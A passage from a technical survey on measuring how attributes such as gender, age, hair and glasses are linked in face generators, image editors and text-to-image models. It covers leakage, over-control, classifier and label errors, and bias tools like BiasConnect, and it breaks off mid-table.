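The researchers removed pictures that raters found too uncanny, and one of the main groups was men with typically female hairstyles. In those pictures, gender had changed but hair had not. Suppose an experimenter edits 100 pictures of women to show men, and 50 have short hair and 50 have long hair. If the experimenter discards 30 of the long-haired men as unrealistic, the share with short hair rises from 50% to 71%, and the generator appears to link gender and hair more strongly than it does.

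Liang and colleagues lost fewer than 3% of their picture pairs this way, so the distortion was probably small. The 2020 study discarded 29% of its pictures because they looked fake or because their gender, skin color or hair length was ambiguous. These would include a picture of a man whose long hair makes his gender ambiguous.

### Leakage in newer editing methods

Face-editing papers from 2025 and 2026 still report many unintended changes, mostly in the baselines that their new methods are meant to improve on. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) found that making people older often altered their glasses, and that one editor, VecGAN++, also changed their gender. In *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), removing a smile changed the person's gender in two of the compared methods. In the baseline editor of *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), adding bangs to a man gave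 him traces of makeup and altered his identity. The same editor tended to intensify women's makeup. According to *CASL* (2026), adding a smile can shift a person's identity, and making hair blond can affect the background.

Researchers chose these examples to show the advantages of their own methods, so they establish that such leakage happens but not how often. *CompSlider* (2025) gives a rate, with an entanglement ratio of nearly 30% for earlier methods and 14.04% for its own. The training term that separated the attributes also made it harder to preserve the image's structure, so another term was needed to correct this.

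A simple alternative is to discard edits that also change attributes meant to stay fixed. *VIBE* (2026) used edited pairs of pictures as training data and required every edit to preserve the person's estimated gender. For edits not meant to change age, it allowed an age difference of at most three years. This is reasonable for training an editor, but it would ruin a test of the generator because it removes the effects the experimenter wants to measure.

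*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* measures leakage between movements of single facial muscles. The average absolute correlation between two movements was 0.16 in real photographs and 0.09 in generated pictures, each of which was supposed to show one of twelve movements. The improvement is real, but the remaining 0.09 is hard to interpret as leakage, because any two movements have a correlation of −0.09 if each picture shows exactly one of the twelve, even when the editor works perfectly.

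Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, require the directions for different attributes to be perpendicular from the start. The usual approach moves a face straight across a classifier's boundary. When they tried this with a classifier for blond hair, hair color, gender and makeup changed together. Some mixing was inevitable because they had deliberately trained the classifier on pictures in which gender predicted blond hair 98% of the time. On a sparsity score, which is higher when an edit changes less, their method reached 61% and the usual approach 21%.

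Using perpendicular directions doesn't guarantee that the other attributes stay fixed, as the glasses in StyleGAN's aging faces show. Bender and colleagues also found that a concept can be spread over several redundant directions, so controlling only one of them may not hold the concept fixed. Their automatic check re-encodes the edited picture to confirm that the intended attribute changed, but it doesn't confirm that the others stayed the same.

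*SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image editors that follow written instructions, giving each instruction a slider that sets its strength. Because all the sliders share the same added weights, turning down one instruction can also alter the result of another. During training, the researchers therefore compute how suppressing each instruction changes the network's output, and encourage these changes to be perpendicular.

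To measure leakage, they move one slider and record how well the pictures match the captions for the other attributes. The leakage score is the average deviation of these matches from their mean, so it is zero if the other attributes don't change. But both the training and the score cover only attributes that have an instruction. Suppose a user asks for longer hair and glasses, and the hair slider also adds a beard. The two sliders' changes could still be nearly perpendicular, because the beard and the glasses are in different parts of the face. No caption mentions beards either, so the beard would go unnoticed, like the earrings in the StyleGAN2 grids.

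### The cost of control

Sometimes the other attribute is supposed to change, as when a man with a beard becomes a woman, and holding it fixed is a mistake known as over-control. If the experimenter holds the beard fixed, the generator has to produce a bearded woman or leave the face partly male, and the measured effect of gender on beards is zero because the experimenter has ruled it out. Holding the beard fixed also removes any effect that passes through it. If beards make faces look older, for example, the experiment misses part of the effect of gender on apparent age.

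*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* discusses the problem using a causal graph. People often raise the inner and outer parts of their eyebrows together. To learn a direction for the inner part alone, the researchers give their linear model the outer-part labels as an extra input, so that the inner-part direction does not have to account for both movements. They warn against adding surprise labels in the same way, because a surprised look is a consequence of raised eyebrows.

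Holding fixed a shared consequence of two unrelated attributes can create a correlation between them. Suppose a face looks surprised exactly when the eyebrows are raised or the mouth is open, and these two attributes are unrelated. Among faces that look surprised, those without raised eyebrows must have open mouths. A model that holds surprise fixed would therefore learn to close the mouth when it raises the eyebrows.

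When labels are missing, the same researchers use projection, and they choose which attributes to project out by trying different sets. They note that projection can weaken the intended edit if two attributes really overlap. For example, if two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.9, removing one's component from the other leaves a vector of length 0.44. Raising the treatment score by 2 then takes a step of about 4.6, which is long enough to risk unrealistic faces.

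Some attributes may not be separable even in principle. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) tried to transfer Vincent van Gogh's identity into new scenes without his hairstyle, but the hairstyle mostly transferred too. The paper leaves open whether hairstyle is part of a person's identity. Gender raises the same difficulty in a face generator. If an experimenter fixes hair length, facial hair, makeup and jaw shape, it is unclear what changing the gender would still alter.

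Which links between attributes an experimenter should keep depends on assumptions about the world, but the experimenter can at least report the effect with and without those links. In the example of longer hair and beards, the experimenter would report both the two-year effect and the zero effect, and list the attributes held fixed for each.

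## How far can the measurement of the outcome be trusted?

Every effect described so far is a difference between two measurements of the outcome attribute. The measurements come from a classifier, from people, or from a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in words. If the classifier links glasses with age, the experimenter may find an effect of glasses on age even though the generator changed only the glasses.

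### Errors that shrink an effect and errors that create one

Two numbers describe the errors of a classifier that sorts faces into old and young. Its sensitivity is the share of old faces that it calls old, and its specificity is the share of young faces that it calls young. If a share p of the faces is old, the share that the classifier calls old is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

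In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) applied this formula to gender. They paid workers to label about 9,000 faces from a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, and 64.2% of the faces were female. A classifier that correctly labeled 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men measured the female share as 61.0%. A less accurate classifier, with rates of 80.1% and 91.9%, measured it as 53.2%, which makes the generator look almost balanced.

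An experiment on a generator subtracts one such share from another. If the error rates are the same with and without the treatment, the terms that don't contain p cancel, which leaves

measured effect = true effect × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The measured effect is 0.93 times the true effect with the better of the two gender classifiers and 0.72 times with the weaker. A true effect of 20 percentage points would therefore appear as 18.6 or 14.4 points.

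Dividing by the factor recovers the true effect. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applies this correction to a drug trial in which 48% of treated patients and 14% of untreated ones counted as recovered. With a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88, the difference grows from 34 percentage points to about 40. But error rates taken from one study may not fit another. For a second outcome from the same trial, the correction produced a negative number of patients.

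The shrinking also distorts comparisons between two effects, because each outcome has its own classifier, which can shrink effects by a different amount. In CAGE, the latent classifier for baldness was only 70.8% accurate. If it gave yes-or-no answers and erred equally often in both directions, the measured effect of age on baldness would be 0.42 times the true effect. CAGE averages probabilities instead, but a weak classifier shrinks those effects too, which may help explain why CAGE identified baldness as the cause of age.

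Errors that depend on the treatment are worse, because they can create an effect from nothing. Suppose that half of the faces look old and that adding glasses changes nobody's apparent age, but that the classifier has these error rates:

| | Old faces called old | Young faces called old | All faces called old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without glasses | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| With glasses | 95% | 25% | 60% |

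The experimenter would measure an effect of ten points when the true effect is zero. Correcting for the classifier's average sensitivity (92.5%) and average specificity (82.5%) would increase the error to 13 points, because the correction divides the measured effect by 0.75 (0.925 + 0.825 − 1). Only correcting each row separately brings both shares back to 50%.

Unequal errors can also hide a real effect or reverse it. In simulations, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found that the estimated effect of a vaccine could be too large or too small, depending on whether the disease test was more sensitive in vaccinated or unvaccinated people.

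### What attribute classifiers respond to

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, looked for such dependences in a set of 40 classifiers trained on CelebA. They encoded a photograph as a latent code and moved the code in the direction that most reduced one classifier's prediction, say for a pointy nose. They stopped when the prediction had fallen by 0.6 or began to rise again. Then they decoded the altered code into a picture and showed it to the other classifiers. Their measure, which they call relative change, is

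(change in the other classifier's prediction) / (change in the first classifier's prediction)

A value of 1 means that the second prediction falls with the first, 0 means that it does not change, and −1 means that it rises as the first falls.

Many of the relative changes, averaged over 400 images per attribute, resembled the correlations between the training labels, but some did not. The relative change was low for being male and having a big nose, which correlate strongly in the labels, and high for pointy noses and smiling, which correlate only weakly. An experimenter therefore can't use correlations in the training data to work out what a classifier depends on.

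It is less clear that the classifiers are responsible for every link. The network that makes the altered pictures also learned from faces, and it may itself add or remove a smile when the nose changes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method for making the pictures can be biased. Their planted example avoids this problem. They added 0.3 times the output of the arched-eyebrows classifier to the output of the smiling classifier, and the relative change between smiling and arched eyebrows in one picture rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The same network made the pictures both times, so the rise must come from the classifier. This was an easy test, however, because the altered classifier directly included the other classifier's output.

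All 40 classifiers share one network and differ only in the last layer. When researchers use such a network to measure both the treatment and the outcome, both measurements come from the same features, so they may change together even when the attributes in the image do not.

### The labels behind the classifiers

How well a classifier can measure an attribute is limited by how clearly its training labels define it. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images for all 40 attributes. The two labelers disagreed about glasses in only three images, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about "young" in 169 images and about high cheekbones in 512, which is about what random guessing would produce. Only 12 attributes reached 95% agreement.

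CelebA also contains duplicate photographs, which should have identical labels. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicates, the original labels conflicted in ten pairs for glasses, 190 for "young" and 860 for "pointy nose".

For the 12 attributes on which people mostly agree, the researchers then checked at least 500 images with each original label. The table shows how often the label was wrong.

| Attribute | Wrong when the label says yes | Wrong when the label says no |
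|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Mustache | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |

An earlier audit, *MAAD-Face* (2020), put the overall accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%. Labels for glasses are accurate enough for most purposes. But two of the oddest results from CAGE, that baldness causes age and that gender causes goatees, concern the two attributes with the least accurate labels in the table. A direction learned from the "bald" labels may partly represent thin or receding hair.

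Wrong labels also make a classifier's published accuracy misleading. Four networks trained on the original labels to detect whether a mouth is slightly open agreed with the original test labels about 94% of the time, but with corrected labels only 85% to 86% of the time. Using the published figure in the correction formula therefore gives too small a correction.

Random labeling errors mainly make a classifier less accurate, but if the errors correlate with another attribute, the classifier learns a false link between the two attributes. Language models that label pictures could introduce such correlated errors on a large scale. The labeling instructions in *Face4FairShifts* (2025) state that wrinkles are closely related to age. A model that follows this hint may mark wrinkles because the person looks old for other reasons, such as gray hair, and a classifier trained on those labels would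 then learn to predict wrinkles from gray hair.

### Reading age from a face

Photographs of the same person with and without a smile can test an age estimator without a generator. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, gave 21 age-estimation systems photographs of 240 people, each with a neutral face and a smile. In photographs of young adults, smiling added 2.4 years to the systems' estimates and 1.1 years to those of human raters. In photographs of people over 60, smiling lowered the systems' estimates by about a year and hardly changed the human raters' averages.

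An experimenter who made young generated faces smile and estimated their age with one of these systems could therefore measure an increase of more than two years, even if the generator linked no other attribute to smiling. How much of that increase is an error depends on what the experimenter means by age. If age means how old people think a face looks, then 1.1 of the 2.4 years are a real effect, probably due to the wrinkles that smiling forms around the eyes.

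These systems date from 2020 to 2022. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) say in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* that the results for machines are likely outdated. They also argue that the usual measure of accuracy, the average distance from a person's real age, mixes two kinds of error, bias and scatter. Bias is how far the estimates for a face are too high or too low on average, and scatter is how widely they spread around their average.

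In experiments on generators, bias in the measurement distorts the result when it changes with the treatment. A bias that is the same in both pictures disappears when the experimenter subtracts one reading from the other, and scatter affects the average less as the number of faces grows. For example, an age estimator that makes everyone five years too old would still measure the average effect of glasses correctly, but one that is right on average and adds three years for glasses would get that effect wrong by three years.

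Bias also changes with age. The estimator in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) overestimated young people's ages and underestimated old people's, crossing over between ages 30 and 40. In one collection, the average error ran from 3.3 years too high for the youngest to 4.8 years too low for the oldest. If a generator aged faces across that whole range, the estimator would underestimate the change by about eight years.

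### Vision-language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models to label attributes in pictures instead of training a classifier for each one. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) found that these models agree strongly on age group, gender and hair color, and that they sometimes labeled these attributes where human annotators had left them out. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, though, because models trained on similar pictures and captions may make the same mistakes.

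Models that estimate age from faces vary a lot in accuracy. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared seven models on mostly young faces and found average errors of 3.2 to 9.0 years. The estimates also shifted when only superficial appearance changed. The most and least accurate of the seven were both vision-language models, so a model's type doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

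Gender looks easier to measure. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), small classifiers that used the internal features of vision-language models recognized gender with about 99.9% accuracy for most models. The features therefore contain the information, but a model might not answer a direct question about gender as accurately. Even very low error rates matter when an attribute is rare. Teo and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to sort faces from Stable Diffusion by gender. CLIP recognized 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men, but for one prompt it put the share of women at 20.3% when it was 18.6%, because there were many more men who could be misclassified as women.

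None of these figures says whether the errors change when a face gains glasses or longer hair, which is what an experimenter most needs to know. (How well model judges match human ones on edited portraits comes up in the section on image editors.)

### Hats, hair and wrinkles in the scores for generators

Experimenters who want to know how much a picture changed overall, rather than whether one attribute did, often measure the distance between the features that a trained network extracts from the picture before and after the change. Researchers also rank face generators by this kind of distance. One example is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features of real and generated faces. A smaller distance counts as better.

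*F?D* (Kabra and Balakrishnan, 2023) measured which attributes these distances respond to. Kabra and Balakrishnan made 1,427 faces with StyleGAN2, using the orthogonalised directions from Balakrishnan's earlier work, and edited each face to change one of 12 attributes. They then built pairs of face sets that differed only in how common an attribute was, and used six networks to compute the distance between the two sets in each pair.

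Networks trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labeled pictures, responded most to hats and hardly at all to wrinkled skin or a frown. So an experimenter who adds glasses to a face and uses an ImageNet network to check whether the rest of the picture changed could miss new wrinkles. A network trained to classify race, age and gender responded much more to hair length than one trained to recognize individuals did. Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that hair length helps to predict gender but not identity.

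Kabra and Balakrishnan acknowledge that adding glasses also made the skin more wrinkled, which they attribute to the correlation between age and wearing glasses. Adding wrinkles also made the eyes squint. The response they measured to glasses must therefore include some response to wrinkles, at least for networks that are sensitive to skin texture.

The wrinkles were visible in the pictures, so a biased age classifier can't explain them, as it could a rise in an age score. But the paper doesn't report how many faces were affected. The researchers also made the glasses with StyleCLIP, which uses CLIP to turn a phrase such as "face with eyeglasses" into an edit, so the link between glasses and wrinkles could come from how CLIP represents a person with glasses rather than from StyleGAN2.

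### Checks for a sound test

The outcome classifier should be trained on photographs in which the treatment and the outcome are unrelated, such as a set where glasses are equally common among old and young people. It also helps to use a different collection from the one used to find the latent direction, because a direction and a classifier learned from the same labels will share their mistakes. A separate collection isn't enough by itself, since older people wear glasses more often in almost any collection. Cohen and colleagues recommend using several classifiers for the same attribute, each trained on different data.

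Special training methods can also weaken a dependence. One method that Cohen and colleagues tested reduced the relative change between blond hair and being male from −0.081 to −0.039. On photographs chosen to break the usual link between the two, it also raised the classifier's score from 0.77 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

However the classifier was trained, the experimenter should measure its error rates separately for faces with and without the treatment. Estimating a rate of 90% to within two percentage points takes about 860 photographs for each of the four combinations of age and glasses. Another option is to paste the same glasses onto real photographs. This leaves the skin unchanged, so any rise in the age reading must come from the classifier.

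A classifier's error rates on photographs may not hold for generated faces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used a classifier with reported accuracies of 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age, and checked it again on faces from the eight generators under study. The check took the attributes named in each prompt, such as one for a young Asian woman, as the correct labels. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not catch a classifier that mistakes glasses for age if the generator gives glasses to most people whom the prompt describes as old.

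Human ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on any classifier, as long as the raters don't know what the experiment is about. In Ganel, Sofer and Goodale's study, each rater saw only one of two photographs of the same face, so nobody could compare them. This precaution matters because people's beliefs about how they judge faces can differ from their actual judgments. In earlier experiments by the same group, participants rated smiling faces as older, then said that they had rated them as younger.

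Human raters also make errors that depend on the treatment. In *Faces or Models?* (2026), they identified the expression correctly on 85% of young faces and 76% of older ones, and older raters did no better on older faces. If a generator aged a face without changing its expression, we could still wrongly conclude from the ratings that the expression had changed.

A placebo change shows how much the readings move when the picture is edited but the treatment stays the same. The random directions in CAGE are too weak for this. A better placebo would change the picture about as much as the glasses do, for instance by adding a necklace or changing the background. If adding glasses raises the age reading by three years and these placebo edits raise it by two, most of the effect may come from editing in general.

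The experimenter should also repeat the test with new random seeds, and refit the latent direction and the classifier each time, because both depend on which photographs were in the training set. Kabra and Balakrishnan repeated each measurement on ten random draws of 1,000 pairs, but they had only 1,427 pairs to draw from. Any two draws would share about 700 pairs, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. Repetition also doesn't remove bias. Teo and colleagues ran their better gender classifier on 30 batches of 400 faces and got a 95% confidence interval of 60.2% to 61.8%, which excludes the true share of 64.2%.

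Testing many pairs of attributes will produce some links by chance. The 40 CelebA attributes form 1,560 ordered pairs, so a threshold of p < 0.05 would yield about 78 false links in a generator with no real links. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00003. A comparison with 100 random directions, as in CAGE, can't produce a p-value below about 0.01, so meeting this threshold would take more than 31,000 directions. A strict threshold guards only against chance, so the false ten-point effect of glasses in the table above would still pass it easily with 2,000 faces.

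## What do changed prompts reveal about text-to-image generators?

Many text-to-image generators run on a company's servers, where users can enter a prompt but can't access the latent code or the internal layers. To test such a generator, experimenters usually write two prompts that differ only in the word for the treatment attribute, such as "a photo of a male librarian" and "a photo of a female librarian", generate many pictures from each, and compare the other attributes.

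Adding one word to a prompt can change several features of the image. In an example from Shukla (2025), *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, the prompt "an old man at a church" produced grim, seated white men. Adding "Asian" produced men who were smiling and standing, in brighter scenes.

### Two groups of pictures, or two versions of one

Comparing a group of pictures from the original prompt with a group from the changed prompt works like a randomized trial, because each picture starts from fresh random noise. For example, the difference between the groups in the share of people with glasses estimates the average effect of the changed word.

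With latent codes, pairs of pictures show which faces changed. To get similar pairs from prompts, the experimenter uses the same random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, for both prompts. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in text-to-image models' pictures.

A shared seed gives both prompts the same noise, but that noise doesn't specify a particular librarian whose gender the word then changes. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that similar prompts with the same seed tend to produce pictures with the same pose, colors and composition, but not necessarily the same semantic details. The two librarians may sit in the same position at the same desk and still have different faces.

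Seeds also affect how well the generator follows the prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion on prompts for specific arrangements of objects. One seed produced 14 correct pictures out of 16, and another produced only 3. An experiment with a few seeds may therefore measure a quirk of those seeds. Using the same seeds for both prompts doesn't change the expected average effect, but it makes the estimate more precise if the paired pictures resemble each other.

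### What a gender word does to clothes and hair

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, used shared seeds to study gender words. They took captions that mention a "person" or "people", made one version with "woman" or "women" and another with "man" or "men", and generated pictures from all three with three versions of Stable Diffusion. An object detector then listed what each picture contained. For each object, they calculated

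C_m / (C_m + C_f)

where C_m and C_f are the numbers of times the object appeared under the masculine and feminine prompts. A score of 0.5 means that the object appeared equally often under both.

In a test of Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 16,507 captions from the photo collection Flickr30k, bow ties, suspenders and fedoras scored 1, shawls 0.02 and veils 0. With a second set of captions, ponytails scored 0.03 and "cocktail dress" scored 1. The "cocktail dress" score probably means that the detector mistook men's evening wear for dresses.

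To check that these differences weren't due to chance, Wu and colleagues repeated one caption with 1,000 seeds. The objects still differed significantly between the prompts.

The gender word mainly affected objects the prompt didn't mention. Objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for men and women in most sets of captions. Naming an attribute in both prompts is therefore a rough way to hold it fixed without a latent direction. But generators sometimes omit a named attribute. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), the prompt "A man with deep wrinkles" produced images of men with no apparent wrinkles. The experimenter therefore has to check the pictures for every attribute the prompt names, including the treatment.

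### BiasConnect

*Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that changes eight attributes in turn and measures how each affects the other seven. The attributes are gender, age, ethnicity, body type, clothing, emotion, disability and environment (indoors or outdoors).

The study used prompts for 26 occupations, such as nurse, athlete and librarian. Each prompt had 26 variants, including two for gender, three for age and six for ethnicity. Five generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, Flux-dev, Playground 2.5 and Kandinsky 2.2) each produced 48 pictures for every original prompt and variant, or 33,696 pictures per generator. A vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2, identified the attributes by answering multiple-choice questions about each picture, though like any such model it can make mistakes.

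To test whether gender affects age, BiasConnect counts the young, middle-aged and old people separately for the "male" and "female" prompts. A chi-square test then gives the probability of age differences at least as large as those observed if the gender word had no effect on age. If it is below 0.0001, the tool draws an arrow from gender to age.

This strict threshold limits chance findings across the 1,456 tests that eight attributes and 26 occupations produce, but it can also miss real effects. If the treatment and the outcome each have two categories, with 48 pictures per prompt, the outcome's share has to differ by about 40 percentage points to pass, for example 30% under one prompt and 70% under the other. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that two attributes are independent.

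### How the sensitivity score works

The chi-square test doesn't show whether changing one attribute makes another more or less evenly distributed, which matters to people who want to reduce a generator's biases. BiasConnect therefore also calculates a score called Intersectional Sensitivity. It compares the pictures from the original prompt with the pictures from all the changed prompts, pooled in equal numbers:

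IS(x→y) = W(original, target) − W(pooled, target)

Here x is the treatment attribute, y is the outcome attribute, and the target is the distribution the user wants, which was an even split in the experiments. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. With two categories, W is the gap between a category's share and its target share.

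Suppose men make up 80% of the athletes from the original prompt and 95% of those from the pooled prompts for six ethnic groups. The distance from a 50% target grows from 0.30 to 0.45, so the score is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. The score is negative because balancing ethnicity has made the gender split less even.

This happened with the real athletes, where the score for the effect of ethnicity on gender was −0.198 and the South Asian athletes in particular were mostly men. For librarians in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score for the effect of clothing on emotion was positive, at +0.115. They looked happy in informal clothes and serious in formal ones, so varying their clothing also varied their emotions.

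One attribute can depend on another even when the score is zero. If the share of men dropped from 80% to 20%, the distance from an even split would be 0.30 before and after, so the score would be zero. The score would also be zero if "old" gave 80% men, "young" gave 20% and the original prompt gave 50%, because the two opposite effects cancel out when the results are pooled. Measuring how one attribute depends on another therefore requires the separate shares for each prompt.

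### Does the score predict what debiasing does?

Shukla and colleagues checked their scores against ITI-GEN, a debiasing method that learns from reference pictures. They used it to even out one attribute at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then recalculated the scores from the new pictures. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged +0.696, ranging from +0.399 for pharmacists to +0.997 for nurses, although the figure for nurses is based on only five arrows.

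Part of this correlation comes from how the scores are calculated, because both start with the original distance from the target and subtract a second distance from it. If the original distance and the two later ones varied independently and by equal amounts, the scores would still have a correlation of 0.5.

Debiasing one attribute with ITI-GEN made another less evenly distributed in 29.4% of cases. This figure counts every negative score, however small, so some of these cases are probably due to random variation between sets of pictures.

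A successor to the paper, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), rescales the score to run from −1 to 1. It reports all the scores in a matrix, whereas the earlier paper drew arrows only for pairs that passed a chi-square test. The librarians' score becomes +0.31 and the athletes' score becomes −0.40.

These new figures also suggest how the researchers calculated the old ones. The published numbers fit the average gap between each category's share and its target share. This measure is simpler than a Wasserstein distance, which requires a distance between each pair of emotions. There is no natural value for the distance between "sad" and "tired", for example. The average gap can be at most 0.375 with four emotions, and 0.115 / 0.375 is 0.31. It can be at most 0.5 with two genders, and 0.198 / 0.5 is 0.40.

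The correlation with ITI-GEN's results was +0.65 this time. It rose to +0.95 when the debiasing itself consisted of changing prompts, but the higher figure mostly confirms that similar prompts give similar pictures when rerun.

The successor also uses the scores to decide which attribute to balance next. This method, InterMit, left an average bias of 0.33 and needed 2.38 steps on average, compared with 0.52 and 3.15 for ITI-GEN. The comparison favors InterMit because it tested ITI-GEN on up to five attributes, and ITI-GEN was designed for at most three. InterMit also changes the prompts directly, so its advantage may not come from the scores.

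The sign of a score depends on the chosen target. When Shukla and colleagues changed only the target, from an even split to the distribution in 48 web photographs of computer programmers, most of whom wore informal clothes, Kandinsky's score for the effect of varying clothing on clothing itself went from +0.88 to −0.79.

### Is it the attribute or the word?

Shukla and colleagues call their method causal because they change the prompt instead of analyzing existing pictures. This is right for the effect of the prompt. The experimenter chooses the word and the noise is random, so a reliable difference between the pictures must come from the word.

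But a word such as "female" can add long hair, makeup, a smile and a younger face at once. The six generators in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) gave men and women such strongly gendered features that a set of 15,000 pictures contained no androgynous figures. If the women also look younger, we can't tell whether the generator links age to gender or to something else it associates with the word. Changing a word can therefore cause the same fat-hand problem as moving along a latent direction.

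Words that don't explicitly refer to gender can also change the gender of the person pictured. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) found that adding "pink" or "child" to a prompt made the person more likely to be female. An experimenter who prompts for librarians in pink shirts to test the effect of color may therefore also get more female librarians.

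As with latent directions, an experimenter can try several wordings for the same attribute, such as "a female librarian" and "a woman who works as a librarian", and report how much the effect varies. The rest of the prompt can also affect the result. *ContextBias* (2026) varied the context in which four generators drew people in various roles. The share of men among web developers changed significantly in only two of the generators. Engineers were men at least 98% of the time in all four, so context could hardly raise that share.

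BiasConnect tests attributes in pairs, and Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture indirect effects. Suppose a generator puts 60% of male librarians and 20% of female librarians in formal clothes, and that 80% of formally dressed people and 30% of the others look serious, whatever their gender. Then 60% of the men and 40% of the women will look serious. With a large enough sample, BiasConnect would draw an arrow from gender to emotion, although gender affects emotion only through clothing.

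The experimenter could detect this by specifying formal clothes in both prompts. If men and women then look serious equally often, clothing explains the difference. This takes more prompts, and it works only if the generator produces the requested clothes.

Shukla and colleagues also apply their method to web photographs, 48 each of computer programmers, male programmers and female programmers. Greater gender diversity was associated with more varied body types in the photographs, but with less varied body types in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images. However, adding "female" to a web search only selects among existing photographs, so this compares a correlation in the photographs with the effect of an intervention in the generator.

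### Asking for rare combinations

To separate attributes that usually go together, an experimenter has to ask for unusual combinations, such as a woman with a beard. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten open generators produce such combinations in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* They used 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together and had a language model write a common counterpart for each. A vision-language model then scored each picture from 0 to 1 for whether both concepts were present and correctly related.

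Every generator scored lower on the rare pairs (0.80 to 0.90) than on the common pairs (0.92 to 0.99). FLUX.2-dev, for example, dropped from 0.99 to 0.90, and OmniGen2 dropped from 0.96 to 0.81. A version of BAGEL that reasons before generating an image scored 0.90 on the rare pairs, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary version.

So these generators can usually break a familiar association when prompted to, but the bow ties and ponytails show that they can still follow it when the prompt doesn't specify the attribute. The pairs tested were general concepts rather than facial attributes, so the scores may not apply to beards or glasses.

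This test didn't include closed generators, but they did better than open ones in another part of the benchmark, where the prompts changed a law of nature and described the visible result. The four closed generators scored 0.63 to 0.67, and the ten open ones scored 0.29 to 0.44.

For the ten open generators, Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of key objects and attributes in these prompts with descriptions, to weaken the names' associations. All ten scores rose, but only by 0.01 to 0.09, and the smallest gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51, so describing an attribute instead of naming it may be worth trying as one of the alternative wordings.

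Discarding pictures that lack a requested attribute can distort the result, as discarding uncanny portraits can. If a prompt for a bearded woman returns a bearded man, the experimenter should count the picture and record which attribute the generator failed to draw, because asking for a beard may have changed the gender.

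## What else do image editors change when asked to change hair or accessories?

An image editor starts from a photograph, so the experimenter can compare the edited face with the original. Nair and colleagues ran the largest published test of such editors on faces and counted an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. They used 549 photographs from CelebA and 517 from CelebSET, a collection of celebrity pictures labeled for skin tone. Their instructions came from a list of 169 attributes, such as crimson red hair or a Stetson hat.

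The instructions formed 35 fixed sequences of four: ten about hair, ten about hats and glasses, five about head position, and ten that mixed these. Each editor applied the first instruction to the photograph, the second to the result, and so on. Five editors processed both collections, and a sixth, SeedEdit 3.0, processed only CelebSET. This produced about 200,000 image sequences, or a million images counting each sequence's starting photograph.

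### From pictures to a matrix

The 169 attributes fall into 35 categories, which describe eight features of a picture: hair color, hair type, hairstyle, mustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position. After every edit, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash named the category that best fitted each feature, or none. The researchers then compared these labels with the ones from before the edit.

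Suppose the researchers ask an image editor to change a clean-shaven man's black hair to crimson red, and the result shows red hair and stubble. Because they didn't ask for stubble, they add 1 to the cell in the row "red hair" and the column "stubble". The full matrix has 35 rows for requests and 35 columns for changes.

Most earlier measures of over-editing give only a score, while the matrix also shows which features changed. But it covers only those eight features, with no columns for age, gender, skin tone, makeup or earrings, so it can't show whether adding glasses makes a face look older. It also misses stranger mistakes, such as the toothbrush that Qwen-Edit often drew when asked for a "toothbrush mustache".

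The table gives the number of unrequested changes per 100 instructions. The first four columns of numbers are for CelebSET.

| Editor | Hair | Accessories | Pose | Mixed | All, CelebSET | All, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 18.8 | 9.3 | 18.3 | 25.1 | 17.8 | not tested |
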